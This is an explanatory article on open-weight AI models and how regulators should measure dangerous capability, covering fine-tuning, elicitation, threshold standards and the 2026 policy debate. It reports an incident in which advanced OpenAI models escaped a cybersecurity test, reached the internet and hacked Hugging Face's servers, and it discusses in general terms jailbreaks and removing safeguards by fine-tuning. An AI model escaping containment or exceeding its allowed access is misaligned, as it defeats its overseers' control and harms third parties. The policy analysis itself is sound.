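# Open-weight release and the standard for judging AI capability

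## Open weights, elicitation and capability thresholds

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France publish the weights of flagship models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Some laws, agreements and company policies require action once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, so somebody has to judge whether a given model has reached it. Open weights complicate that judgement because people who download a model can train it further and build tools around it, and may get more out of it than the developer did in testing. Regulators and developers therefore have to decide whether publishing the weights should change the standard of judgement.

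### What weights are and what publication allows

A language model computes its output from an input using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The finished weights therefore hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code to run them has a working model without having paid to train it.

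An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one, which would also provide the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Users of such a model cannot reproduce it from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, but they can still change it.

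When a developer publishes a model's weights, downloaders can adapt the model to purposes the developer never planned, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The main method is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data or tasks. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of this typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and the agency expected the difference to grow. Downloaders can also run the model on their own or rented machines, which suits both a hospital that wants to keep patient data in-house and someone who wants no record of their requests.

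Some safeguards are habits trained into a model's weights, such as refusing certain requests, while others are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a downloader can trivially switch off the separate filters, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Mistral reported an average refusal rate of 96.6% on harmful requests across three public tests when it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, but warned customers that the protections on its own servers do not come with the weights, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The refusal rate was measured on the model as Mistral released it, so it is weak evidence of how a retrained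 copy would respond.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Casper and colleagues compare two episodes at OpenAI that show the difference. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which were soon being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing the weights but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

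Taking a model off one website does little to stop its spread once people can share it directly. Mistral released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that works without a central server. A developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep it. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. A licence can forbid particular uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms explicitly prohibited.

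Size somewhat slows the spread of open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy quantization, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report of November 2026. A single consumer machine basically cannot run it. Users of such large models tend to depend on commercial data centres, and the NTIA treats that dependence as relevant to whether takedown requests can work. This effect is probably temporary, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

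### Release modes

Publishing a model's weights is at one end of a range of release modes. The modes below differ mainly in how much the developer can still do after outsiders start using the model.

| Release mode | What outsiders receive | Controls that stay with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | All of them, including the decision whether to release |
| Access for vetted people | A hosted copy, or in some cases the weights under an agreement | Choice of who takes part; monitoring and withdrawal if the copy is hosted |
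| Hosted service, through a website or a programming interface (API) | Answers to their inputs | Identity checks, filters, monitoring, usage rules, corrections, withdrawal |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised copy that stays on the developer's servers | The same, plus screening of the training data |
| Published weights | The model itself | Licence terms, and whatever safeguards training put into the weights beforehand |

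Hosting does not make a model safe. Users get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly written prompts, and the NTIA cites work in which researchers removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, the developer of a hosted model can respond to such discoveries, which a developer can no longer do in the case shown in the last row.

Developers can also move through the modes in stages, so that problems have time to surface before access widens. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this, at least in form. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model arrived on Moonshot's hosted service on 23 October 2026, and Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November. They appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to look for problems. According to research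 that the NTIA quotes, substantial study of a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Moonshot had also announced the date for the weights before anyone outside had used the hosted version, so the stage looks more like part of a launch schedule than a safety check.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, so it matters how their capabilities are judged. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points on this index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap corresponds to a lag of four months.

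The four-month estimate depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI says the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best work. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that poor third-party hosting may make open models look worse than they are on private tests. The lag also varies by field. For cyber capabilities, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, and Epoch AI found 6 to 7 in October.

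Newer releases may have narrowed the overall gap. Mozilla reads the same index as showing a gap of five points on 1 September. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, released after that date, at 55, against 53 for the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro placed first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. By Moonshot's own figures, it beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of command-line work, 65.7 to 58.2, but loses to it on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, 74.7 to 100. Four months remains a fair central estimate of the overall lag. The evidence up to May gives more reason to think that estimate too low than too high, but there is some sign that open-weight models have been catching up since.

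### Elicitation

Scores like these depend on how the tester uses the model. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to do it after training has finished. A tester can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory or repeated attempts. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. Its list contains only methods that do not change the weights. For open-weight models, Casper and colleagues also count fine-tuning as a way to draw out capabilities that a model does not show in its released form.

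Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on ZeroBench, a set of hard puzzles about images, are a harmless example of how the same weights can get different scores. The model got 29.8% right when the testers averaged its score over five attempts, and 39.0% when they counted a puzzle as solved if any one of the five attempts succeeded. When they also let the model write and run Python code, again with five attempts, it reached 63.0%.

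The middle figure applies only if somebody can recognise the right answer among five. That is easy when a wrong answer is obvious, as when a program crashes. If the user can't check the answers, 29.8% better reflects how useful the model is to them.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. K3.1 Pro is a product of it: Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The extra training covered hundreds of fields and used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Agent Arena, which estimates how much better or worse than average each model does in real work sessions, put K3 at +0.9% and K3.1 Pro at +5.1%. On reliability at running commands, the score rose from −4.5% to +7.9%. Moonshot started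 from an existing set of weights, but it also replaced some of the model's internal layers, so the training may not explain the whole gain, and presumably few downloaders could afford a run on that scale.

Elicitation can also change how models compare. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, K3.1 Pro leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, by 72.8 to 41.2 when neither has tools. With tools, the gap narrows to 92.7 against 81.6. A tester who saw only the scores without tools would greatly underestimate the DeepSeek model's competence.

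### Capability thresholds and three standards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a rule, agreement or company policy requires action, such as stronger security, notice to a regulator or a halt to release. For example, a cyber threshold might cover any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. The puzzle scores show that a threshold also depends on how the ability is measured, though the wording usually gets most of the attention. If a rule took effect at 50% on ZeroBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall below the line at 29.8% and 39.0% but above it at 63.0%, and "50% on ZeroBench" doesn't specify which score counts. A rule can specify this in at least three ways.

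A capability threshold can be based on demonstrated capability, meaning what the model has done in a test. Other people can inspect the test record and repeat the test. But an ability nobody has tested for is treated as absent. A developer that tried only plain prompts would report 29.8% in good faith, and one that wanted to stay under the threshold would have a reason to stop there. Test results can also overstate capability. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them harder to public benchmarks, in which case a model that passes a public test may do less well elsewhere.

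A rule can instead use reasonably elicitable capability, meaning what a competent actor could get from the model with a stated, realistic effort. This needs more evidence, because the assessor has to say who the actor is and what resources they have, run tests that make full use of those resources, and give some reason to think that a little more work would not have changed the result. AISI already relates its experiments to different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. The estimate will be too low if the assessor imagines too weak an actor, the testers work badly, or someone invents a better scaffold a month later. It will be too high if expert testers get results that no likely user would. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks, so two honest teams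 could reach different answers.

Merely possible capability is whatever someone could make the model do with unlimited effort. To show that a model is below a threshold by this standard, a developer would have to prove that no amount of further training could bring it to that threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone could. With an unlimited budget, an actor could overwrite every weight, and the resulting ability would come entirely from the new training, not the original release. The NTIA's concern about open weights rests largely on the fact that adapting a model costs much less than building one, and a standard without a budget doesn't account for that difference. Such a standard would rarely miss a dangerous model, but it would also flag many harmless ones.

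Few people would want to regulate on the last of these, and a rule that used only demonstrated capability would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore likely to be about how much effort counts as reasonable under the middle standard, and the answer may depend on how the model is released. If the estimate for a hosted model proves too low, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the service. The developer can't do this for copies of published weights, which is the main argument for holding them to a stricter standard. Many respondents to the NTIA's consultation, however, held that a release matters only for the risk it adds to what closed models and other tools already make possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was a hosted service on 4 November 2026 and a public download with the same abilities a day later. The dispute is over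 whether it should have had to meet a different standard from then on.

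## Why public weights may call for a stricter capability standard

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the same model before and after its weights were made public, so any argument that it should then have faced a stricter standard must depend on something else. The usual argument is that publication changes who decides how the model is modified. This argument has four premises, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

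### The argument

1. A capability threshold exists to prevent harm from the use of a model, not to grade the model's performance in a test.
2. Once a developer has published the weights, it no longer decides how people use or alter the model.
3. When many people have the weights, the most able person who is willing to do harm sets how bad the outcome can get. The relevant quantity is therefore a maximum over those people, not an average.
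4. Nobody can undo the publication.

It follows that regulators should judge an open-weight model by its reachable capability, which is the highest ability that a specified class of downloaders could get from the weights within a stated budget and time. Let $D$ be that class, and let $C(w, a)$ be the capability that downloader $a$ can get from the weights $w$ with the skill, money, data and time that the rule assumes. Then

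$$R(w) = \max_{a \in D} C(w, a)$$

and the model crosses a threshold $T$ when $R(w) \ge T$. Since any downloader can leave the model as it is, $R(w)$ is never lower than the as-released capability. The formula also works for a hosted model, but there the developer chooses who is in $D$ and what they may change, and it can revise both choices later.

Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 60 on a hypothetical danger scale. A new model scores 45 as released. A modestly funded team raises its score to 57 by retraining it and building tools around it, and a well-funded team raises it to 64.

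| Standard | Score it uses | Verdict at a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability, from tests of the released model | 45 | Below |
| Reasonably elicitable capability, with the modest team as the assumed actor | 57 | Below |
| Reachable capability, with both teams among the downloaders | 64 | Above |
| Merely possible capability | No upper limit | The developer cannot show that it is below |

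Averaging scores across downloaders would hide the problem. If a thousand people run the model as released and the two teams alter it, the mean score is 45.03, although one team's model is well over the threshold. The result also depends on whether the rule counts the well-funded team, so the choice of which downloaders to count matters as much as the formula.

### The dispute of July 2026

Many of the objections to this argument came up in a public dispute in the summer of 2026. After reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which was added later.

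The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They don't say how to measure a model against a threshold. Their emphasis on demonstrated harms is hard to reconcile with reachable capability, which requires acting on what somebody could do before anybody has done it. But they also praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming (testing a model by playing the attacker), and retraining a model to see how dangerous it gets is a form of red teaming. A signatory could consistently accept the stricter measurement and still oppose a ban.

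Anthropic did not sign. In a post of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that the company had ever advocated banning them. He thought that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought that whether open models pose a greater risk should "emerge from testing" and not be decided beforehand.

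Amodei's proposal does not call for a separate threshold either, but in practice it seems to come close to requiring that models be judged by reachable capability, because a test can only reveal whether open weights add risk if the testers do to the model what downloaders would do to it. His later plan, published on 30 November, would let government agencies or licensed third parties carry out the tests. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, the plan would also let the authorities block a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A developer that publishes weights would find it hard to show such an improvement, because downloaders can remove most safeguards.

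Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported two days before the letter that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and noted that closed laboratories stand to gain from scrutiny of their open competitors. OpenAI later signed the letter, so a company's name on one document is weak evidence of its position. The signatories include companies that sell chips and computing power to the people who run open models. These motives are a reason to check both camps' arguments, which may still be right.

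US policy was moving away from a stricter standard at the time. In August, Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies.

### Capability is not harm

A model with a high capability score may never hurt anyone. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is how severe and widespread the sources of harm are, exposure is how exposed people are to them, and vulnerability is how badly the harm affects those it reaches. A model's capability affects only the hazard. If hospitals and power companies fix the software flaws that a model could exploit, the risk falls but the model's score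 stays the same.

The rule could refer to harm directly. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that does this, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it had reason to expect that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. To block the model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

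Judging a model by the harm it would cause fits the purpose of a threshold better than a test score does. But the judge cannot observe future harm, so she would still have to estimate capability, using evidence of what the model could do for the people likely to misuse it. For published weights, the estimate would have to cover altered copies, because people will use those too. Waiting for harm to occur is a reasonable policy only when the developer can withdraw the model after the first incident.

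The objection does show that the number 60 needs a justification, because any threshold contains assumptions about how exposed and vulnerable people are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit. Its guidelines, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote together and published in November, treat the same as-released capability as acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient society is when the model comes out. Better defences are thus a reason to raise the threshold, but not to ignore what downloaders can do with the model.

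### How different closed models are

Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede this but reply that closed models are not safe by default, since outsiders can breach or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways nobody outside the company detects. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise denies that open systems are inherently less secure.

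Good evidence supports part of this. Chan and colleagues say that many of their arguments also apply to fine-tuning through a developer's own service, where the filters may be easy to get around. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models, whose weights were not public, had broken out of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

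As far as theft is concerned, hosting a model differs from publishing its weights only in degree, because a thief who has copied the weights can do everything a downloader can, and the developer can't get them back. Suppose that users of a hosted model can get it to score 50 at most, while a well-funded thief could get it to score 64. If the chance of theft is 5% over the years in which the model matters, hosting leaves a 5% chance that such a team obtains the weights, and publication makes it close to certain. The developer can widen this difference by spending more on security. According to InfoCom, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

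A provider can respond to misuse of a model it hosts, whereas nobody can do so for all copies of a model once its weights are published. This looks like a difference in kind, but it matters only if the provider notices the misuse and reacts. A company with weak security and a poorly screened fine-tuning service has a weak claim to a more lenient standard than the one applied to open developers. It should at least have to test what customers can turn the model into through that service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) takes the compatible view that regulation should consider capability, risk and enforceable controls, and not openness alone.

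Test results so far provide little evidence on whether public weights call for a stricter standard. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 study by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent built on the model, at least as well as every DeepSeek model. So openness does not determine how secure a model is at release. But the testers attacked the models as released, and the case for a stricter standard concerns what happens after somebody retrains them.

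### The most able downloader

The best reason to judge a model by what one team in a thousand can do with it is that the team can share its work. Tse and colleagues point out that people with few resources don't have to make difficult modifications themselves, because a better-equipped team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result. In the invented example, everyone could start from 64 once the well-funded team had uploaded its version.

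Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their guardrails deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. However, removing refusals is cheap and does not by itself teach the model anything new. A team that had spent a lot to raise a model's dangerous abilities might well keep the result to itself, particularly if it was planning a crime.

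In that case the maximum describes a single team, and the formula doesn't count how many others come close. Chan and colleagues instead consider a whole class of actors, such as small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack, in which each actor has its own costs and motives. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of an attack for the class, so more of its members will find one worthwhile, though not necessarily all. On this approach, a model that ten thousand people can bring to 64 is much worse than one that only a single team can, whereas the formula gives both the same score.

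The maximum capability that any actor can get from a model is a good measure when a single success would be catastrophic, as with a pandemic, or when the altered model is likely to spread. It is a poorer measure for harms that add up over many small cases, such as fraud, where what the typical criminal can do matters more than what the best one can. It can also mislead if the most able actor doesn't need the model, an issue that the comparison with existing models should address.

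### The benefit to defenders

A standard based on the most that anyone willing to do harm could do with a model also leaves out everyone who would use it to prevent harm. The signatories of the July letter emphasize defensive uses, arguing that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses.

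The best example for supporters of open-weight release comes from the attack on Hugging Face. When the company's staff asked frontier models for help analysing the intrusion, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. The company benefited because no outside provider could refuse its requests, and critics worry about open weights for the same reason.

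The incident provides little evidence about thresholds, though, because GLM-5.2 was already public and nothing suggests that the defenders needed a model beyond a danger line. Part of the problem was that the closed providers' filters could not distinguish victims from attackers, and providers can reduce that problem without publishing weights. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models to find and fix security flaws, according to The Next Web. Vetting takes time, however, so such a scheme does not help an organisation that is still unvetted when an attack begins, whereas defenders can use published weights without permission.

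Amodei doubts that broad access generally favours defenders. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. Chan and colleagues note that cheaper fine-tuning can also help states to monitor, deter or retaliate against attackers, which gives attackers more to lose. They still expect the net effect to favour malicious use, but they are substantially uncertain about how the balance will shift as models improve, especially in cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues argue that open release lowers the overall risk only if defences adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

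The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. Defenders can repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, but distributing a vaccine takes longer. That could justify a higher threshold for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. It would not justify measuring only the released model, because defenders as well as attackers will alter it. A security team, for example, will adapt a downloaded model to its own systems. Comparing attack with defence therefore requires knowing what each side can do with the weights, including after altering them.

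### What permanence adds

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can always release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Waiting keeps both options available, which is a reason to delay release when the evidence is limited. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the related conclusion that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

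Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then the company offered wider access through a hosted service. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Laws that rely on correcting models after release cannot work for open models. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi observes that open-weight models cannot have a kill switch and that the bill's scope excludes them. He supports the bill, but he also argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. If legislators want a rule to cover open models, it has to apply mainly before publication.

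Because release is permanent, a model's reachable capability can also rise afterward, even though the weights stay the same. Chan and colleagues describe a rapid fall in the cost of fine-tuning. A method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights, cut the number of parameters to train on GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, with results that appeared to be about as good. A later method combined LoRA with quantization and reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold. If such progress continues, the modest team that got the new model to 57 this year might get it to 60 in two years on the same budget. A rule based on reachable capability therefore has to specify how many years after release it covers.

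Permanence affects how sure an assessor should be, but does not by itself determine what to measure. If an estimate of 57 could easily be five points too low, the developer of a hosted model might reasonably release it and watch, but a developer about to publish the weights should first do more tests or leave a margin. Permanence also benefits users when a model turns out not to be dangerous, because they can't lose a downloaded copy to a provider's decision or a government order. By contrast, thezvi mentions that American export controls temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5, a closed model.

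### Why effort needs a limit

If $D$ includes someone with unlimited money and time, the formula becomes the standard of merely possible capability and fails for the same reason: $C(w, a)$ depends on the actor and hardly on the model. A large model that scores 10 as released would get the same $R(w)$ as one that scores 45, and both would be ruled out.

Supporters of reachable capability can answer that their definition includes a budget. This answer works only if the budget is well below the cost of building a comparable model from scratch. Tse and colleagues are looser than that. They want assessors to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible for a well-resourced actor, with expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the developer's own team. Such a group could presumably train a capable model without the download. With a budget that large, the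 standard comes close to having no limit, and the score depends more on the group's resources than on the release.

### Two remedies

If a regulator accepts that published weights call for more caution, it can respond in one of two ways, which people often confuse. It can test the altered model against the ordinary threshold of 60, or it can keep testing the model as released and apply a lower threshold, say 50, to open-weight models.

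Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for dangerous tasks to measure how capable it could become at them, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes. Such tests are expensive, and their quality depends on the testers. A lower threshold is much cheaper to apply because it needs no retraining, but it assumes that alteration raises every model's score by about the same amount. A threshold of 50 assumes a gain of ten points.

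Tse and colleagues recommend that assessors judge an open-weight model by the capability a well-resourced downloader could extract through fine-tuning, not by the model as released. They also recommend that an open-weight model count as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a proprietary one. The second recommendation can be read as a consequence of the first. If fine-tuning typically adds ten points, a threshold of 60 for fine-tuned models is equivalent to a threshold of 50 for models as released. On this reading, a regulator who applied the lower threshold to the fine-tuned model would count the effect of fine-tuning twice.

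The next table shows what happens to three invented models. Model A is the one from the earlier example.

| Model | As released | Highest after alteration | Altered score against 60 | As-released score against 50 | Altered score against 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 64 | Above | Below | Above |
| B | 40 | 52 | Below | Below | Above |
| C | 52 | 55 | Below | Above | Above |

A lower line on its own can pass a dangerous model and fail a safe one. The line allows for a gain of ten points from alteration, but Model A gains 19. It passes even though a downloader can raise its score above 60. Model C fails even though it gains only three points, which is too few for any downloader in the class to make it dangerous.

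Model B shows how a regulator can count alteration twice. It scores 40 as released, below the lowered line of 50, and 52 after alteration, below the original line of 60, so it passes under either remedy alone. It fails only when the regulator compares the altered score with the line it has already lowered by ten points to allow for alteration. That is equivalent to scoring the model at 62 against the original line, and nobody in the class can raise its score that high.

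### When a lower line has its own ground

A regulator can use both the altered score and a lower threshold without double counting if the lower threshold addresses a danger that the altered score leaves out. Tse and colleagues offer several reasons for a lower threshold, but not all of them meet this condition. One is that more actors can modify the model, which the altered score already accounts for by taking the maximum over actors. Another is that developers can no longer monitor use or restrict access, so the same dangerous capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops. The altered score leaves this danger out. A hosted model and a published one might both have a maximum score of 52, and the hosted one would still be safer if its provider catches some of the people who try to misuse it.

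The size of the reduction should then depend on how much misuse monitoring prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that expected harm doubles with every five points on the scale, and that the regulator chose 60 on the assumption that providers stop half of all serious attempts at misuse. Publishing the weights lets through twice as many attempts, which is equivalent to five points, so the line for open models should be 55. Model B, which scores 52 after alteration, passes. If the regulator instead assumed that providers stop three-quarters of attempts, publication lets through four times as many, so the line should drop ten points to 50, and Model B fails. This doesn't count the effect of alteration twice, because all ten points come from lost monitoring.

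Nobody has a good figure for the share of attempts that monitoring stops, since providers know only about those they detect. The relation between points and harm is just as uncertain. Policymakers could still ask a regulator to give its reason for a lower threshold and show that the altered score does not already account for it. Tse and colleagues don't quantify their reduction, and they recommend judging four factors together (the deployment environment, the likely sources of threat, the model's capability and society's resilience) rather than testing each separately. That makes it hard to check whether a decision has counted something twice.

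The loss of monitoring after release can also be counted twice, at different stages. Many rules require an assessment of whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then another of whether its safeguards are good enough for release. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, the absence of controls after release is a reason to set the threshold lower. It also affects the later evaluation, where the remaining risk depends on whether safety training survives fine-tuning. If the later stage already takes full account of this loss of control, the threshold does not need to. The case for a lower open-weight threshold is much stronger when crossing it leads straight to a decision on release, with no second stage.

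Some reasons for a margin also apply to the altered score. The testers may have missed a better method, or fine-tuning may get cheaper in the years after release. If the testers think their result for model B could be five points too low, they should add five points and compare 57 with the threshold of 60. The model still passes. Tse and colleagues also suggest that a community that finds and reports threats might justify raising the thresholds for open models over time.

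Where good tests of altered copies exist, it seems clearly better to compare their results with the ordinary threshold, and to lower that threshold only for lost monitoring that no later stage considers. Such tests are rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices that they propose for such models. Only one family met all four, and most met none. For a model that nobody has tried to alter before release, a lower threshold for the as-released score is a crude substitute for these tests, but it is better than relying on 45 alone. It would also give developers a reason to do the missing tests, provided that a good result let them use the ordinary threshold.

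## Which downloader the standard should assume

Anyone who tests an altered model has to decide whose alterations to imitate. Downloaders range from a student with a laptop to a national laboratory, and they would get very different results from the same weights. The standard therefore needs a reference downloader, meaning an assumed actor with a stated level of skill, money, data, computing power and time.

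### What a regulator has to specify

Skill determines which methods the actor can use, since many people who can write a clever prompt could not retrain a model. Data matters because a biology company with years of private laboratory records can teach a model things that a team of programmers can't. Computing power determines whether the actor can retrain all the weights or only a small added set, and time determines how many failed attempts the actor can make. Money buys more of everything else, including longer runs. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, AISI found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text, so earlier tests with tighter limits had underestimated what attackers could do.

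The appropriate scoring rule also depends on the actor. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more ZeroBench puzzles when one success in five attempts was enough, and an attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts and identify a success might do better still. A tester who reports the best of five is therefore making an assumption about the attacker's budget.

Developers often leave such assumptions vague. The taxonomy includes a survey of the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The coding company Magic was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing someone with three months, $1 million of computing power and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and some describe no actor at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published no such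 descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Outside reviewers can push a developer to be clearer about the attackers it assumes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing altered versions of gpt-oss before the release. One of its six most urgent recommendations was to state what computing power, expertise and data the assumed attackers had. OpenAI did so in its published paper, which assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

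### The candidates

Tse and colleagues divide downloaders into four tiers.

| Tier | What the actor has | What the actor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Ready-made software for running models | Use published jailbreaks and other bypass tools, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developer | One server and public tools | Fine-tune cheaply with methods such as LoRA, or edit parts of the model |
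| Professional team | An engineering staff | Retrain the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actor | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Anything the developer's own team could do |

The ordinary user is too weak a reference, because a test based on this tier would measure little more than the released model with its refusals bypassed. The skilled developer is a reasonable minimum, since public tools let a great many people reach that level. The well-resourced actor is too strong a reference, because such an actor may not need the download. That leaves the professional team, but this label does not specify how much the team can spend or whether it includes a virologist.

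The threat-actor taxonomy is more exact. It describes an actor by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four levels and each of the others has five, which allows 12,500 profiles. One worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone. He has less than $1,000, one to six months and access to a shared university laboratory, and he can run a model but not retrain it. In the four-tier scheme he is an ordinary user, like somebody who downloads the model out of curiosity. The four tiers don't record his training or his access to a laboratory, which make him far more dangerous.

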